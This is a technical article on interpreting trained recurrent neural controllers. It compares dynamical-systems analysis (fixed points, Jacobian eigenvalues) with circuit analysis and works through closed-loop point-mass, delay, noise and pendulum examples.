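# Dynamical-systems analysis and circuit analysis of trained recurrent neural controllers

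## Recurrent controllers and the two ways of analysing them

A recurrent neural controller is a trained neural network that chooses actions in an environment based on current and past observations. Unlike a feedforward network, it has an internal state that persists from one step to the next and serves as its memory. Such controllers steer simulated vehicles, balance pendulums, control walking robots and play games. Training adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until its behaviour is good enough, but the resulting strengths are many numerical values that don't show how the network produces that behaviour.

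Researchers have two main ways of explaining how a trained recurrent controller works. Dynamical-systems analysis treats the state of the whole network as a point moving through a space of possible states, and examines where the point comes to rest, where it circles, and which disturbances die away. Circuit analysis looks for the few units and connections that produce a given behaviour.

### Memory and the closed loop

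The simplest recurrent controller follows the update rule

h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b).

The hidden state h(t) is the list of the unit activities at time step t, and x(t) is the observation that arrives at that step. The matrix W holds the recurrent weights, and its entry Wᵢⱼ is the strength with which unit j at one step drives unit i at the next. U feeds in the observation, b gives each unit a constant offset, and tanh squeezes each unit's total into the range from −1 to 1. A readout turns h(t) into an action, such as a(t) = V h(t), where V is another matrix of trained weights. Gated designs such as the LSTM and the GRU use a longer formula because they also compute how much of the old state to keep at each step. They still have the form h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)), and most of the analysis relies only on this form.

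Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, define a state as the set of variables that, together with the present input, determines what happens next. By that definition, h(t) is everything the network retains of its past. If two different histories lead to the same h, the network will respond identically to the same later inputs.

Memory is useful when a single observation does not settle the right action. A cart's position does not show whether the cart is rolling left or right, and the correct push depends on the direction. A controller that retains the previous position can subtract it from the current one to estimate the velocity. Memory also lets a controller average noisy observations. A unit that follows h(t) = 0.9 h(t−1) + 0.1 x(t) cuts the variance of independent noise to about 5 percent, but it trails a steadily moving signal by nine steps. Delay is harder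 to handle, because if an observation is five steps old, the controller's own last five actions have already changed the situation, and it needs some record of them to estimate the present. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025), a review of how brains move bodies, also attributes animals' need for prediction to delay, since muscles respond slowly and nerve signals have a long way to travel.

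A controller works in a closed loop because its action changes the environment, which then supplies the next observation. A network that labels restaurant reviews runs in an open loop, since its output does not affect the next word it reads. The environment's state s follows some rule s(t+1) = E(s(t), a(t)), the observation depends on s (perhaps on an earlier s, with noise added), and the network's update closes the loop. The system that evolves by itself is therefore the joint state of s and h. A network that settles down in isolation can still drive this joint state into growing swings, because stability depends on a matrix that covers both the network and the environment.

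### Mapping the motion

The usual procedure goes back to *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012), which works in continuous time, where the state changes smoothly according to a differential equation. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) sets out the version for networks that update in steps, in which a few formulas differ.

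The analyst first holds the input constant, because a varying input changes the update rule from step to step and leaves no fixed dynamics to analyse. Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero for tasks in which it was a series of brief pulses. For a network that had to produce a sine wave whose frequency was set by a steady input, they kept that input on, and the fixed points they found did not exist without it. A controller receives observations continually, so an input of zero may not correspond to any situation it encounters. It therefore makes sense to repeat the search for fixed points at several typical observations.

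Next comes the search for states that the update leaves unchanged. For a fixed input x, define

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²,

half the squared size of the update. It equals zero exactly at fixed points and is small wherever the state moves slowly. An optimiser adjusts h, leaving the weights alone, until q stops falling. Simply running the network forward would also find stable fixed points, but it would miss the saddles, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. Saddles often lie on the border between two outcomes, so missing them means missing how the network decides. Because q can have many minima, the search starts from many places, normally states that the network visits while it works. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000 of them.

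Researchers must judge how small q has to be before a point counts as fixed. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted anything below 10⁻⁸. The method is still in use, and thresholds still vary widely. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) required 10⁻¹⁰ and used only six starting points for each rhythm, while *JEDI* (2026) set 10⁻¹⁵ for a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for motor-cortex recordings. Researchers cannot prove that any of these searches found every fixed point. Slow points, where q is small but not zero, also matter, because the network can use one as a memory if the state there drifts too slowly to change noticeably during a task.

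At each point p that the search returns, the analyst replaces the update rule F with its linear approximation. A small deviation d(t) = h(t) − p then follows d(t+1) ≈ J d(t), where the Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives of F at p. For the tanh rule, its entries are (1 − pᵢ²)Wᵢⱼ. A unit whose activity at p is close to 1 or −1 therefore barely responds to small changes in its inputs, whatever its weights. Because J depends on p, the same network can behave quite differently around different fixed points.

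Each step multiplies a deviation along an eigenvector of J by the corresponding eigenvalue λ. The deviation shrinks if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1. The time constant, |1/ln|λ||, is the number of steps over which the deviation changes by a factor of e (about 2.7).

| Eigenvalue | What a small deviation does | Time constant (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.17 | shrinks to about a sixth at each step | 0.6 |
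| −0.5 | halves and changes sign at each step | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | fades gradually | 9.5 |
| 0.9 ± 0.3i | spirals inward, once round in about 20 steps | 19 |
| 0.999 | hardly fades, so it can store information | 1,000 |
| 2 | doubles at each step | 1.4 (growth) |

In continuous time, a deviation shrinks if the real part of the eigenvalue is negative. This differs from the discrete-time test, but the phrase "the eigenvalues of the Jacobian" appears in papers on both discrete-time and continuous-time models, so a reader has to check which test applies.

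A second Jacobian, taken with respect to the input, describes how an observation displaces the state. The network then multiplies that displacement by J at each step, so only the part along slow directions lasts long. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used this to explain networks that classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average review was about 175 words long. The network in effect kept a running total, with positive words pushing the state one way along a line of nearly fixed points and negative words pushing it the other way.

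The last step is to plot the trajectories and fixed points on the first two or three principal components, which are the directions along which the recorded activity varies most. This gives a readable phase portrait. For the Yelp network, two or three components captured about 90 percent of the variance, but a direction with little variance may still have a strong effect on the output.

In their best-known example, Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three input lines, which makes eight possible memories. A search starting from 600 states the network had visited found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory, and sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. To test whether the saddles governed switches between memories, they picked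 one transition and raised the size of the relevant pulse from 0 to 1 in small increments. As the pulse grew, the trajectories passed closer to the saddle, then switched to the other memory.

Linear approximations hold only near the point around which they are made. Pollock (2020) stresses in *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics* that around an unstable point they predict unlimited growth, while the network's actual state soon enters a region with different dynamics. The size of the region where the approximation holds varies from network to network. In the sine-wave task, the oscillation ran far from any fixed point, but the eigenvalues at the fixed points still gave the right frequency for all 51 settings. Sussillo and Barak confirmed that the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic term along every trajectory, a check that any such analysis ought to include.

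### A network with one unit

A single unit with a recurrent weight of 2 and no input is enough to run through the procedure by hand:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)).

The fixed points satisfy h = tanh(2h), which has three solutions: zero, about 0.96 and about −0.96. The Jacobian is now one number, the slope of tanh(2h), which equals 2(1 − h²) at a fixed point. The slope is 2 at zero, so that point is unstable. It is about 0.17 at the outer points, so they are stable, and a small deviation from either one shrinks to about a sixth of its size in one step. Starting at 0.1, the state goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94 and on towards 0.96. The first step or two nearly double it, as the slope at zero predicts, but the prediction then fails because tanh keeps the state below 1.

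This network is a one-bit memory. Its state settles at 0.96 from any positive starting value and at −0.96 from any negative one.

Suppose we add a constant input c, so that h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + c). With c = 0.3, the three fixed points move to −0.91, −0.31 and 0.98. The border is now closer to the lower memory, so a smaller disturbance can erase it. As c rises further, the lower stable point and the unstable point approach each other, and at c ≈ 0.53 they meet at −0.71 and vanish. This is called a saddle-node bifurcation. Above that value, only the fixed point near the top of the range remains, and the network converges to it from any starting state. Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021), in *Gated Recurrent Units Viewed Through the Lens of Continuous Time Dynamical Systems*, found the same bifurcation in a single gated unit. The unit has either one stable point or two with an unstable point between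 them, except in the borderline case where a pair is just appearing.

The state still slows down near where the pair of fixed points vanished. With c = 0.6 and a start at −0.96, the state rises, but near −0.74 it moves by only 0.034 per step. A search would report a slow point there, a minimum of q that is not zero. The state takes twelve steps to cross zero. If the input stops after eleven, the state has reached only −0.15 and falls back to −0.96. If the input lasts one more step, the memory flips permanently. The network therefore ignores brief inputs of this strength and responds to sustained ones, which follows from the map but would be hard to guess from the weight alone.

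Changing the weight also changes the map. With any weight between −1 and 1, zero is the only fixed point and is stable, so the state decays to zero and its earlier value is lost. With a weight of −2, the state settles into a two-step cycle between 0.96 and −0.96.

### Taking the network apart

Circuit analysis tries to find the part of a network responsible for one behaviour, which is measured by a number. For an agent that turns left or right at a junction after a cue, the number might be the difference between its outputs for the two turns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about the transformer networks behind chatbots, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, meaning a set of components or represented features and the connections that pass information between them. The definition requires a graph without cycles. A recurrent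 network has cycles, but unrolling it in time removes them. Unit 12 at step 5 and unit 12 at step 6 become separate nodes, joined by the recurrent weights.

The researcher next looks for candidates by recording activity during the behaviour and finding units that follow a relevant quantity, such as the side on which the cue appeared. In networks that process images or maps, the natural candidate is a channel, a grid of units that apply the same weights at different places. A candidate may also be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many units. A simple decoder can show that the quantity is present in the activity, but not that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) insist on this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, because networks often encode properties that the task never required.

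The weights between candidate units suggest how they affect each other. Two units that excite each other can hold a signal, and two that inhibit each other can compete until only one stays active. For candidate directions, the effect of direction u on direction v is vᵀWu. A circuit proposed from the weights still needs a test, because a saturated unit transmits hardly anything even through a large weight.

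In ablation, the researcher silences a unit, or holds it at its average activity, and measures how much the behaviour suffers. Activation patching is more precise than ablation and needs two runs that differ in one respect, such as whether a cue appears on the left or the right. The researcher copies the activity of the candidate units from one run into the other at a chosen moment and lets everything else proceed as normal. The effect is the measure of behaviour in the original run minus the same measure in the patched run. If the agent with the left-hand cue now turns right, the copied units carried the memory of the cue. Path patching does the same for the signal along a single connection.

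The one-unit memory shows why the details of these operations matter. Copying in 0.96 from another run flips the memory, as expected. Setting the unit to zero for one step places the state exactly on the unstable point, where the slightest noise determines which memory returns. Replacing its value with the mean over equal numbers of positive and negative runs has the same effect, because that mean is also zero. Only holding the unit at zero throughout removes the memory. Anyone who ablates a recurrent unit therefore has to choose how long to ablate it. In a closed loop, the intervention also changes the action, which changes the next observation and, through it, the activity of other units.

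Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while the connections outside it carry activity from a different run. They report that in practice a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour. Redundancy is one reason. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice waiting to make a movement, in which the activity pattern in a motor area recovered quickly after researchers briefly silenced one half of the area, but did not recover before the end of the delay when they silenced both halves. Silencing only one half would have suggested that the area did not matter much. Components of artificial networks compensate similarly, so a weak effect from removing a part is poor evidence that the part has no role.

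The last step in a circuit analysis is to state the algorithm by saying what each part does. For example, "These six units store the side of the cue, and the readout compares them with the current heading." Researchers can use such a description to predict the results of interventions that nobody has tried yet. An analysis that shows only that the six units matter has located the mechanism but not explained it.

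Single units are often poor building blocks for circuit analysis, because one unit can carry several meanings. Suppose a network stores two quantities, u and v, using one unit with activity u + v and another with activity u − v. Each unit responds to both quantities, and silencing either one damages both memories. But half the sum of the two activities gives u exactly, and half the difference gives v, so each quantity corresponds to a direction in the space of activities rather than to a single unit. Researchers call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have units by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues treat it as unproven, since polysemantic units can also arise when a network has enough units for all its features, as in the example.

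### Two views of what explains behaviour

Neuroscientists have argued over the same division for longer, and David Barack and John Krakauer named the two sides in 2021. The Sherringtonian view, after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing nerve connections, holds that particular neurons and the links between them explain behaviour. The Hopfieldian view, after John Hopfield, whose model networks stored memories as attractors, explains behaviour by movement through a space of population activity. Hopfieldians accept that neurons and wiring produce and explain this space, but they explain behaviour by the space itself. Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view for thought, but grant that tracing connections may be enough to explain simple reflexes; trained controllers fall somewhere between reflexes and thought.

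In *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) put the two views up for debate at a conference, with Barack and Krakauer among the speakers. They attribute the rise of the Hopfieldian view to two things: researchers could record from many neurons at once, and single cells had failed to explain much of cognition. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) connect the dispute to AI research, where some researchers study circuits by building upward from the parts and others look first for representations spread over the whole network. They argue that neither level gives a complete picture.

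The disagreement between the two approaches is less sharp for artificial networks, because the researcher has every weight and can record every unit. The weights, biases and input completely determine the vector field, so a correct circuit and a correct phase portrait of the same controller cannot contradict each other. In low-rank networks, whose recurrent weights are built from a few pairs of vectors, researchers can even derive one description from the other. For most trained networks, the open question is which description is short enough to understand and still predicts what the controller will do.

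Phase portraits, like circuits, can be tested causally. Sussillo and Barak's graded pulses were an intervention, and the saddle accounted for the result. A researcher can also displace the whole hidden state along one direction and check whether it returns at the rate that the eigenvalue predicts. Hu and colleagues include trajectories through a state space among the possible mechanisms of a network, along with neurons and circuits, and hold all of them to the same standard of evidence. A plot of fixed points is as weak without an intervention to test it as a list of suggestive units that nobody has ablated.

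The fair way to compare the two kinds of analysis is by what each lets a researcher predict about the controller. At a minimum, an analysis should predict the next action from recent observations. A good one should also predict how the controller recovers from a push or a false reading, and how long recovery takes. Eigenvalues of the joint system are most useful for this. It should predict what size of disturbance, length of delay or level of noise makes the controller fail, with the state crossing a boundary and not returning. Finally, it should identify a change to a weight, unit or input that would alter the behaviour in a specified way and leave the rest unchanged.

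## Steering a point mass: closed-loop stability, delay and noise

A mass that slides along a line without friction is one of the simplest objects that a controller needs memory to steer. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained a network of 100 units to bring such a mass to rest at zero. At each step the network receives the mass's position x but not its velocity y, and its action a is a push that changes the velocity:

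x(t+1) = x(t) + y(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + a(t).

The network follows the tanh rule, with one column of input weights m and one set of output weights z:

h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + m x(t+1)), a(t+1) = zᵀh(t+1).

The starting position and velocity are random numbers between −2 and 2, and an episode lasts 50 steps. Training reduces the average of x² + y² over the episode, using gradients through both the environment and the network. For their theory, Ger and Barak drop the tanh, which makes little difference while the activities are small. This makes the whole loop linear, so a single matrix describes it.

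### The joint matrix

The joint state consists of the position, the velocity and the 100 unit activities. Each row below shows how one part of it depends on the joint state one step earlier. Together the entries form a 102 × 102 matrix P.

| Next value of | from x | from y | from h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 | zᵀ |
| h | m | m | W |

The weights m appear twice because the network observes the new position, x + y. The mass comes to rest at zero from every starting state only if every eigenvalue of P has magnitude less than 1.

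The recurrent weights W fill only one block of P. The eigenvalues of W describe how the network would behave with the mass held at zero, so that the observation never changed. These eigenvalues don't depend on how strongly the position drives the units or how strongly the units drive the push, but the stability of the loop depends on both.

### Four overlaps

The point is easiest to see when W has rank one, so that W = uvᵀ for vectors u and v. Ger and Barak had some reason to assume this, because in the tanh networks they trained from small random weights, W ended up with one eigenvalue far from the others, which clustered near zero.

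With W = uvᵀ and no tanh, the update becomes h(t+1) = m x(t+1) + u (vᵀh(t)). After the first step, the hidden state is therefore always a mixture of two fixed patterns, h(t) = x(t) m + b(t) u. The amount of m is simply the current position. The amount of u is a single number b, which serves as the network's memory. Substituting the mixture into the update and the readout gives

b(t+1) = (vᵀm) x(t) + (vᵀu) b(t)

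a(t) = (zᵀm) x(t) + (zᵀu) b(t).

Four overlaps between weight vectors now determine the loop. The overlap zᵀm carries the position straight to the push, vᵀm writes the position into memory, vᵀu sets how much of the memory survives each step, and zᵀu lets the memory affect the push. The 102 variables have shrunk to x, y and b, and the eigenvalues satisfy

(λ − vᵀu) ((λ − 1)² − zᵀm) = (zᵀu)(vᵀm).

Multiplying this out gives the cubic equation that Ger and Barak derive. They also keep a fourth coordinate, which duplicates the position and adds only an eigenvalue of zero.

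If the right-hand side is zero, the eigenvalues are vᵀu and 1 ± √(zᵀm), and at least one of the last two always has a magnitude of 1 or more. A memory that the network writes but never reads, or reads but never writes, therefore cannot stabilise the mass, however well it retains information. The table applies the equation to three illustrative sets of overlaps, which do not come from trained networks.

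| Nonzero eigenvalue of W (vᵀu) | zᵀm | (zᵀu)(vᵀm) | Largest eigenvalue of the loop, in size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none, because W = 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.26 (unstable) |
| none, although W is not 0 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.81 (stable) |
| −1.1 | −1.47 | 2.744 | 0.30 (stable) |

All the eigenvalues of W are zero in the first two rows, but only one of the two loops is stable. In the second row the memory lasts a single step, so the push is −0.6 x(t) + 0.5 x(t−1), which equals −0.1 x(t) − 0.5 (x(t) − x(t−1)). The first term is a weak push against the position, and the second is a stronger push against the latest change in position, which serves as the estimate of velocity. In the last row the network is unstable by itself, with activity that changes sign and grows by 10 percent at each step, but the complete loop settles quickly.

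### Three stages of training

Ger and Barak found that the loss falls quickly, then stays on a plateau, then falls again.

In the first stage, the network learns to apply a force opposite in sign to the position. The recurrent weights hardly change, so the theory sets them to zero, and the eigenvalues are 1 ± √(zᵀm). For example, if zᵀm = −0.04, the eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.2i, with magnitude √1.04, or about 1.02. The mass then oscillates with a period of about 32 steps, and an error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 50 steps.

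An unstable policy can still be much better than doing nothing. A mass that starts at zero with a velocity of 1 and receives no push is 50 units away when the episode ends. Under the policy with overlap −0.04, it never gets further than about 11. With an overlap of +0.04, the larger eigenvalue would be 1.2 and an error would grow about 9,000-fold, so the loss rises much more steeply on the positive side of zero. This explains why networks that began with many different overlaps all finished the first stage with a small negative one. A formula for the loss that depended on zᵀm alone matched the simulations closely. The best overlap is closer to zero for longer episodes, because a growing oscillation has more time to increase the loss.

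The plateau lasts until the dominant eigenvalues of P fall below 1 in size, which requires the network to estimate velocity. If zᵀm stays at −0.04, vᵀu is zero and the product (zᵀu)(vᵀm) rises to 0.03, the dominant eigenvalues shrink from 1.02 to 0.99 in size, and a swing now fades to about 60 percent of its size over 50 steps. With vᵀu at zero, g = −zᵀm and c = (zᵀu)(vᵀm), the loop is stable exactly when c < g < 2c − c². The left-hand inequality ensures that a stationary mass still gets a push towards zero, and the right-hand one ensures enough resistance to movement to damp the swings.

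The loss stalls because a change that helps early in an episode does harm later. If zᵀm goes from −0.04 to −0.09 while the network has no memory, the mass starts back towards zero sooner, but errors grow 8.6 times in 50 steps instead of 2.7 times. Ger and Barak modelled this conflict with two simplified losses, one for the state after three steps and one for the size of the dominant eigenvalue. Training on the early loss alone drove the eigenvalue away from stability, and training on the late loss alone brought it straight down. Only a mixture reproduced the inward zigzag of the real networks. The theory also predicted that changing the episode length would shift the balance between the two losses. When they trained networks from the same starting weights, short episodes pushed the eigenvalue up and long ones brought it down. This is good evidence for the explanation because they varied the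 episode length directly. The zigzag is largely due to training with plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients, the path was smooth and the plateaus were usually shorter.

Ger and Barak call this stage "building a world model", though the model is only an estimate of one unobserved number. They tracked it by fitting the network's pushes to −k₁x − k₂y, where x is position and y is velocity. A controller that follows this formula exactly gives a stable loop when 0 < k₁ < k₂ < 2 + k₁/2, so it must push more strongly against velocity than against position. The fitted values entered the stable region just as the plateau ended.

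In the final stage, the controller learns to bring the mass to zero quickly and without swinging. The output weights can now grow because the velocity estimate keeps stronger pushes from destabilising the loop. A third eigenvalue, negligible during the plateau, grows and begins to affect the motion, so the two fitted gains now describe the motion only approximately. Early and late performance still conflict, and when one part of the episode improved from one training epoch to the next, the other usually got worse. With an added penalty for strong pushes, training went through the same three stages but produced controllers that let the mass swing more.

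### The same network trained by imitation

To find out whether the loop itself affects learning, Ger and Barak trained a second network, the student, in an open loop, starting from the same architecture and initial weights. They fed independent random numbers into a trained controller, the teacher, and trained the student to reproduce its outputs. They then tested the student with the point mass.

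Both networks improved similarly until about the end of the first stage, when they diverged and the student's loss with the mass rose to a sharp peak before recovering. Almost none of this was visible in the imitation error, which fell roughly tenfold while the loss with the mass fell about ten thousandfold.

A student policy can imitate its teacher well on random inputs and still fail to stabilize the mass. Suppose the teacher pushes by −0.04 x(t) + 0.03 x(t−1), the stable policy from the example above, and the student pushes by −0.04 x(t) + 0.015 x(t−1). On random inputs, the student's squared error is 9 percent of the variance of the teacher's output. But when the student controls the mass, the swings grow because the dominant eigenvalues have magnitude 1.005. A real mass moves gradually, so x(t) and x(t−1) are nearly equal. When the mass is almost still, the teacher's push is about −0.01x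 and the student's is about −0.025x, two and a half times as strong. Random inputs change completely from step to step, so training on them gave little weight to the nearly equal pairs that matter most for control.

Research on imitation learning has found the same weakness more generally. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the environment is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. The errors grow through feedback between the environment and the imperfect imitator. Expert data that cover enough situations can prevent this, even in unstable environments. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, committing to several actions at a time and collecting data away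 from the expert's usual path. So a simplified model of a controller network may reproduce the network's recorded outputs well and still fail when it steers in the network's place.

### Tracking a moving target

Ger and Barak then gave a network the harder task of following a target in two dimensions with a cursor. The target's motion along each axis was the sum of two sine waves, with the four frequencies being 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 cycles per second. The network had 100 linear units, received the positions of the cursor and the target, and controlled the cursor's acceleration for 30 seconds at a time.

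The loss fell in steps again, and each drop came when the network began to follow the next higher frequency. The eigenvalues of W changed at the same points. While the network was learning the second frequency, its tracking of the first temporarily got worse, much like the conflict in the simpler task. Imitation again produced a peak in the loss. Here the student did not learn to track from random inputs, but only from the inputs produced by a cursor the teacher controlled.

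People who practised a similar task with mirror-reversed movements also learned the low frequencies first. This comparison is suggestive at best, because many learning systems learn slow patterns before fast ones. Ger and Barak also divided each learning time by the total length of training, so the results match only in the order and relative timing of learning for four frequencies.

The theory covers only linear networks, although tanh networks went through the same stages in experiments. Both tasks are simple and have linear environments, and training used direct gradients, whereas most reinforcement learning has to estimate gradients from noisy or infrequent rewards. The stages are also not inevitable. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe, 2026) gives conditions under which a controller keeps its loop stable throughout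 training. That controller is a memoryless network steering a system with a single, fully visible variable, so it has no hidden velocity to infer.

The joint state is still useful for nonlinear controllers, even though a single matrix no longer describes the whole motion. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) analyses the joint state of trained agents and finds that they return to a repeating pattern after either the environment or the hidden state is disturbed.

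### What delay does

In these experiments, the network receives the position of the mass immediately. If the observation arrives one step late, the stable network in the second row of the table of overlaps becomes unstable. The largest eigenvalue of the loop rises from 0.81 to about 1.04, although the network's weights are unchanged.

An even simpler system shows why. Let x be an error that the controller can correct directly, and let it remove a fraction k of the error it observed d steps ago:

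x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−d).

Without delay, each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the loop is stable for k between 0 and 2. With one step of delay, trying a solution of the form λᵗ gives

λ² − λ + k = 0.

For k up to 1/4, both solutions are real and lie between 0 and 1, so the error decays without oscillating. Above 1/4, they form a complex pair whose product is k, so each has magnitude √k, which reaches the stability limit of 1 at k = 1. One step of delay therefore halves the upper limit on the gain. At exactly k = 1, the error repeats every six steps (1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0) because each correction is based on the previous step's error.

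With a delay of d steps, the loop is stable when 0 < k < 2 cos(dπ/(2d+1)). The upper limit is about 0.62 for two steps of delay and 0.28 for five. For long delays it is roughly π/(2d+1), so doubling the delay nearly halves it. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits this condition to earlier work by Levin and May and by Kuruklis, and extends it to pairs of coupled variables.

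Delay also enlarges the state. With one step of delay, the next correction depends on x(t−1), so predicting x(t+1) requires both x(t) and x(t−1). Each further step of delay adds another past value to the state. A phase portrait that omits these past values can show trajectories crossing, as if the same state had two different futures.

Jian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Delay-induced anomalous density-polarization relation in chiral active matter*, encountered this in a simulation of 32,000 moving particles that turn towards their neighbours' direction after a delay. They reduced the motion of one particle to the equation above, with sin x(t−d) in place of x(t−d) and noise added. For a delay of five steps, the theory gives a six-dimensional state. In the simulated data, adding earlier values to the state improved predictions until it included six successive values, and made no detectable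 difference after that.

Li (2024), in *Toward Neuronal Implementations of Delayed Optimal Control*, handles a total delay of two steps in a simple muscle model by adding two state variables for commands still in transit. Li then shows that three different minimal circuits of linear neurons implement the same controller with very different firing rates, so the circuit cannot be determined from the delay and behaviour alone.

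### What noise adds

Suppose an independent random push with variance s² also moves x at every step. The long-run variance V then measures how far x typically strays from zero. The figures below are calculated from the equation, not measured in experiments.

Without delay, the variance must satisfy V = (1 − k)²V + s², so V = s²/(k(2 − k)). With one step of delay, let C be the average product of two successive values of x. Multiplying the equation by x(t) and averaging gives C = V − kC. Squaring both sides of the equation and averaging gives V = V + k²V − 2kC + s². Together they yield

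V = s²(1 + k) / (k(1 − k)(2 + k)).

Jian and colleagues obtain the same formula, along with versions for delays of up to five steps.

| Delay | Largest stable k | V at k = 0.5 | V at k = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 2 | 1.33 s² | 1.01 s² |
| one step | 1 | 2.4 s² | 7.3 s² |
| two steps | 0.62 | 6.7 s² | unstable |

Without delay, raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 makes control slightly more precise. With one step of delay, the same change triples the variance, although the loop is still stable. The best value of k drops from 1 to about 0.47, which is about 47 percent of the stability limit, and it stays close to that percentage of the limit for longer delays.

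Berret and Jean (2026), in *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems*, found a similar result in a model of a person holding a forearm upright. As they lengthened the sensory delays, the best strategy used lower feedback gain and tensed opposing muscles more. Stiff muscles resist a push with no sensory delay.

A noise-free portrait leaves most of this out. At k = 0.9 it shows a stable fixed point at zero both with and without delay. The size of the eigenvalues, 0.95 with one step of delay and 0.1 without, does give some warning, but it doesn't depend on the strength of the noise, so it can't show whether x will stay within an acceptable range. The portrait and eigenvalues are also the same whether the random error is in the push or in the sensor. With sensor error, the variance is k² times the value in the table. Without delay, raising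 k from 0.5 to 0.9 then increases the variance from 0.33 s² to 0.82 s², whereas the same change reduces the variance caused by random pushes.

Noise can sustain oscillations that the portrait appears to rule out. With one step of delay and k = 0.9, a single disturbance causes a swing with a period of about six steps that takes dozens of steps to fade. New disturbances keep restarting it, so a recording shows continual, irregular oscillation around a stable fixed point. Jian and colleagues observed such oscillations in their particles below the stability limit, and true limit cycles above it. In a plot of x(t) against x(t−d), noise-driven swings cluster around the fixed point, whereas a limit cycle forms a ring with few points in the middle. A more direct test in simulation is to switch off the noise and see whether the oscillation dies away.

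Memory can undo much of the harm. A controller that remembers its last action can add it to the old observation, estimate where x is now, and respond to the estimate. One linear recurrent unit is enough:

a(t) = −k a(t−1) − k x(t−1).

At k = 0.9 this reduces the variance from 7.3 s² to 2.0 s². No controller with this delay can get the variance below 2 s², because the two latest random pushes have not yet reached its sensor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) applies the same principle to a larger controller, training it without delay and adding a predictor afterwards. Such a predictor needs an accurate model of the environment. For the point mass, the model is just the assumption that an action of size a moves x by a.

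The unit's self-connection is the entire circuit for handling delay. With this connection cut, x still returns to zero in noise-free tests, but more slowly and with more oscillation. The cut more than triples the variance when noise is present.

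## Balancing a pendulum and moving an arm: patterns made by the network and by the loop

A pendulum is harder to control than a sliding mass because gravity pulls it away from the upright position with a strength that depends on the angle. Arie et al. (2007) trained a recurrent network over several hundred trials to swing up a pendulum without access to the pendulum's rotational speed. *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers* (Huang, Singh and Rajan, 2024) examines how activity in such a network changes during learning.

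The networks had 64 tanh units, which fed one small network that chose the torque and another that estimated future reward. Some networks received only the pendulum's angle, and others also received its angular velocity. Reinforcement learning updated the weights 100 times, with 1,024 simulation steps per update. Under the environment's standard settings, the strongest torque can hold the pendulum still only within about 24 degrees of straight up or straight down, so the controller has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build enough speed to raise it from the bottom.

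### A ring with two fixed points

Training shaped the activity of the angle-only networks into a ring when plotted on the first two principal components, and position around the ring matched the pendulum's angle. A ring suits an angle because 359 degrees and 1 degree are neighbours. But the ring is weak evidence about the recurrent weights. If the network receives the angle as a cosine and a sine, as is usual in this environment, the inputs already lie on a circle, and units with no recurrent connections would also trace a ring.

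A stable fixed point of the network appeared early in training and moved gradually towards the activity that goes with an upright pendulum. An unstable one appeared later and settled at the activity for a hanging pendulum. The pendulum's own equilibria have the opposite stability, since without torque it stays near the bottom after a small push but falls from the top.

There is no contradiction, because the network and the pendulum follow different rules. As a toy version, let φ be the position on the ring, with φ = 0 for upright, and suppose that the network moves along the ring by

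φ(t+1) = φ(t) − k sin φ(t).

The slope of this rule is 1 − k at upright and 1 + k at hanging, so for k between 0 and 2 the upright point is stable and the hanging point is unstable. Gravity accelerates the pendulum in proportion to +sin θ, opposite in sign to the sine term in this rule. A controller has to move the pendulum away from hanging and keep it upright. An unstable point in the network could help start the movement by amplifying small deviations until they produce a useful torque, but Huang and colleagues did not test this by displacing the hidden state. A stable point in the network does not guarantee that the pendulum stays up, because that depends on the joint matrix, as it did for the point mass.

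They do not state which input they held constant during the search. The choice matters because an input of zero represents the upright position if the network receives the angle itself, but corresponds to no angle if the network receives the angle's cosine and sine.

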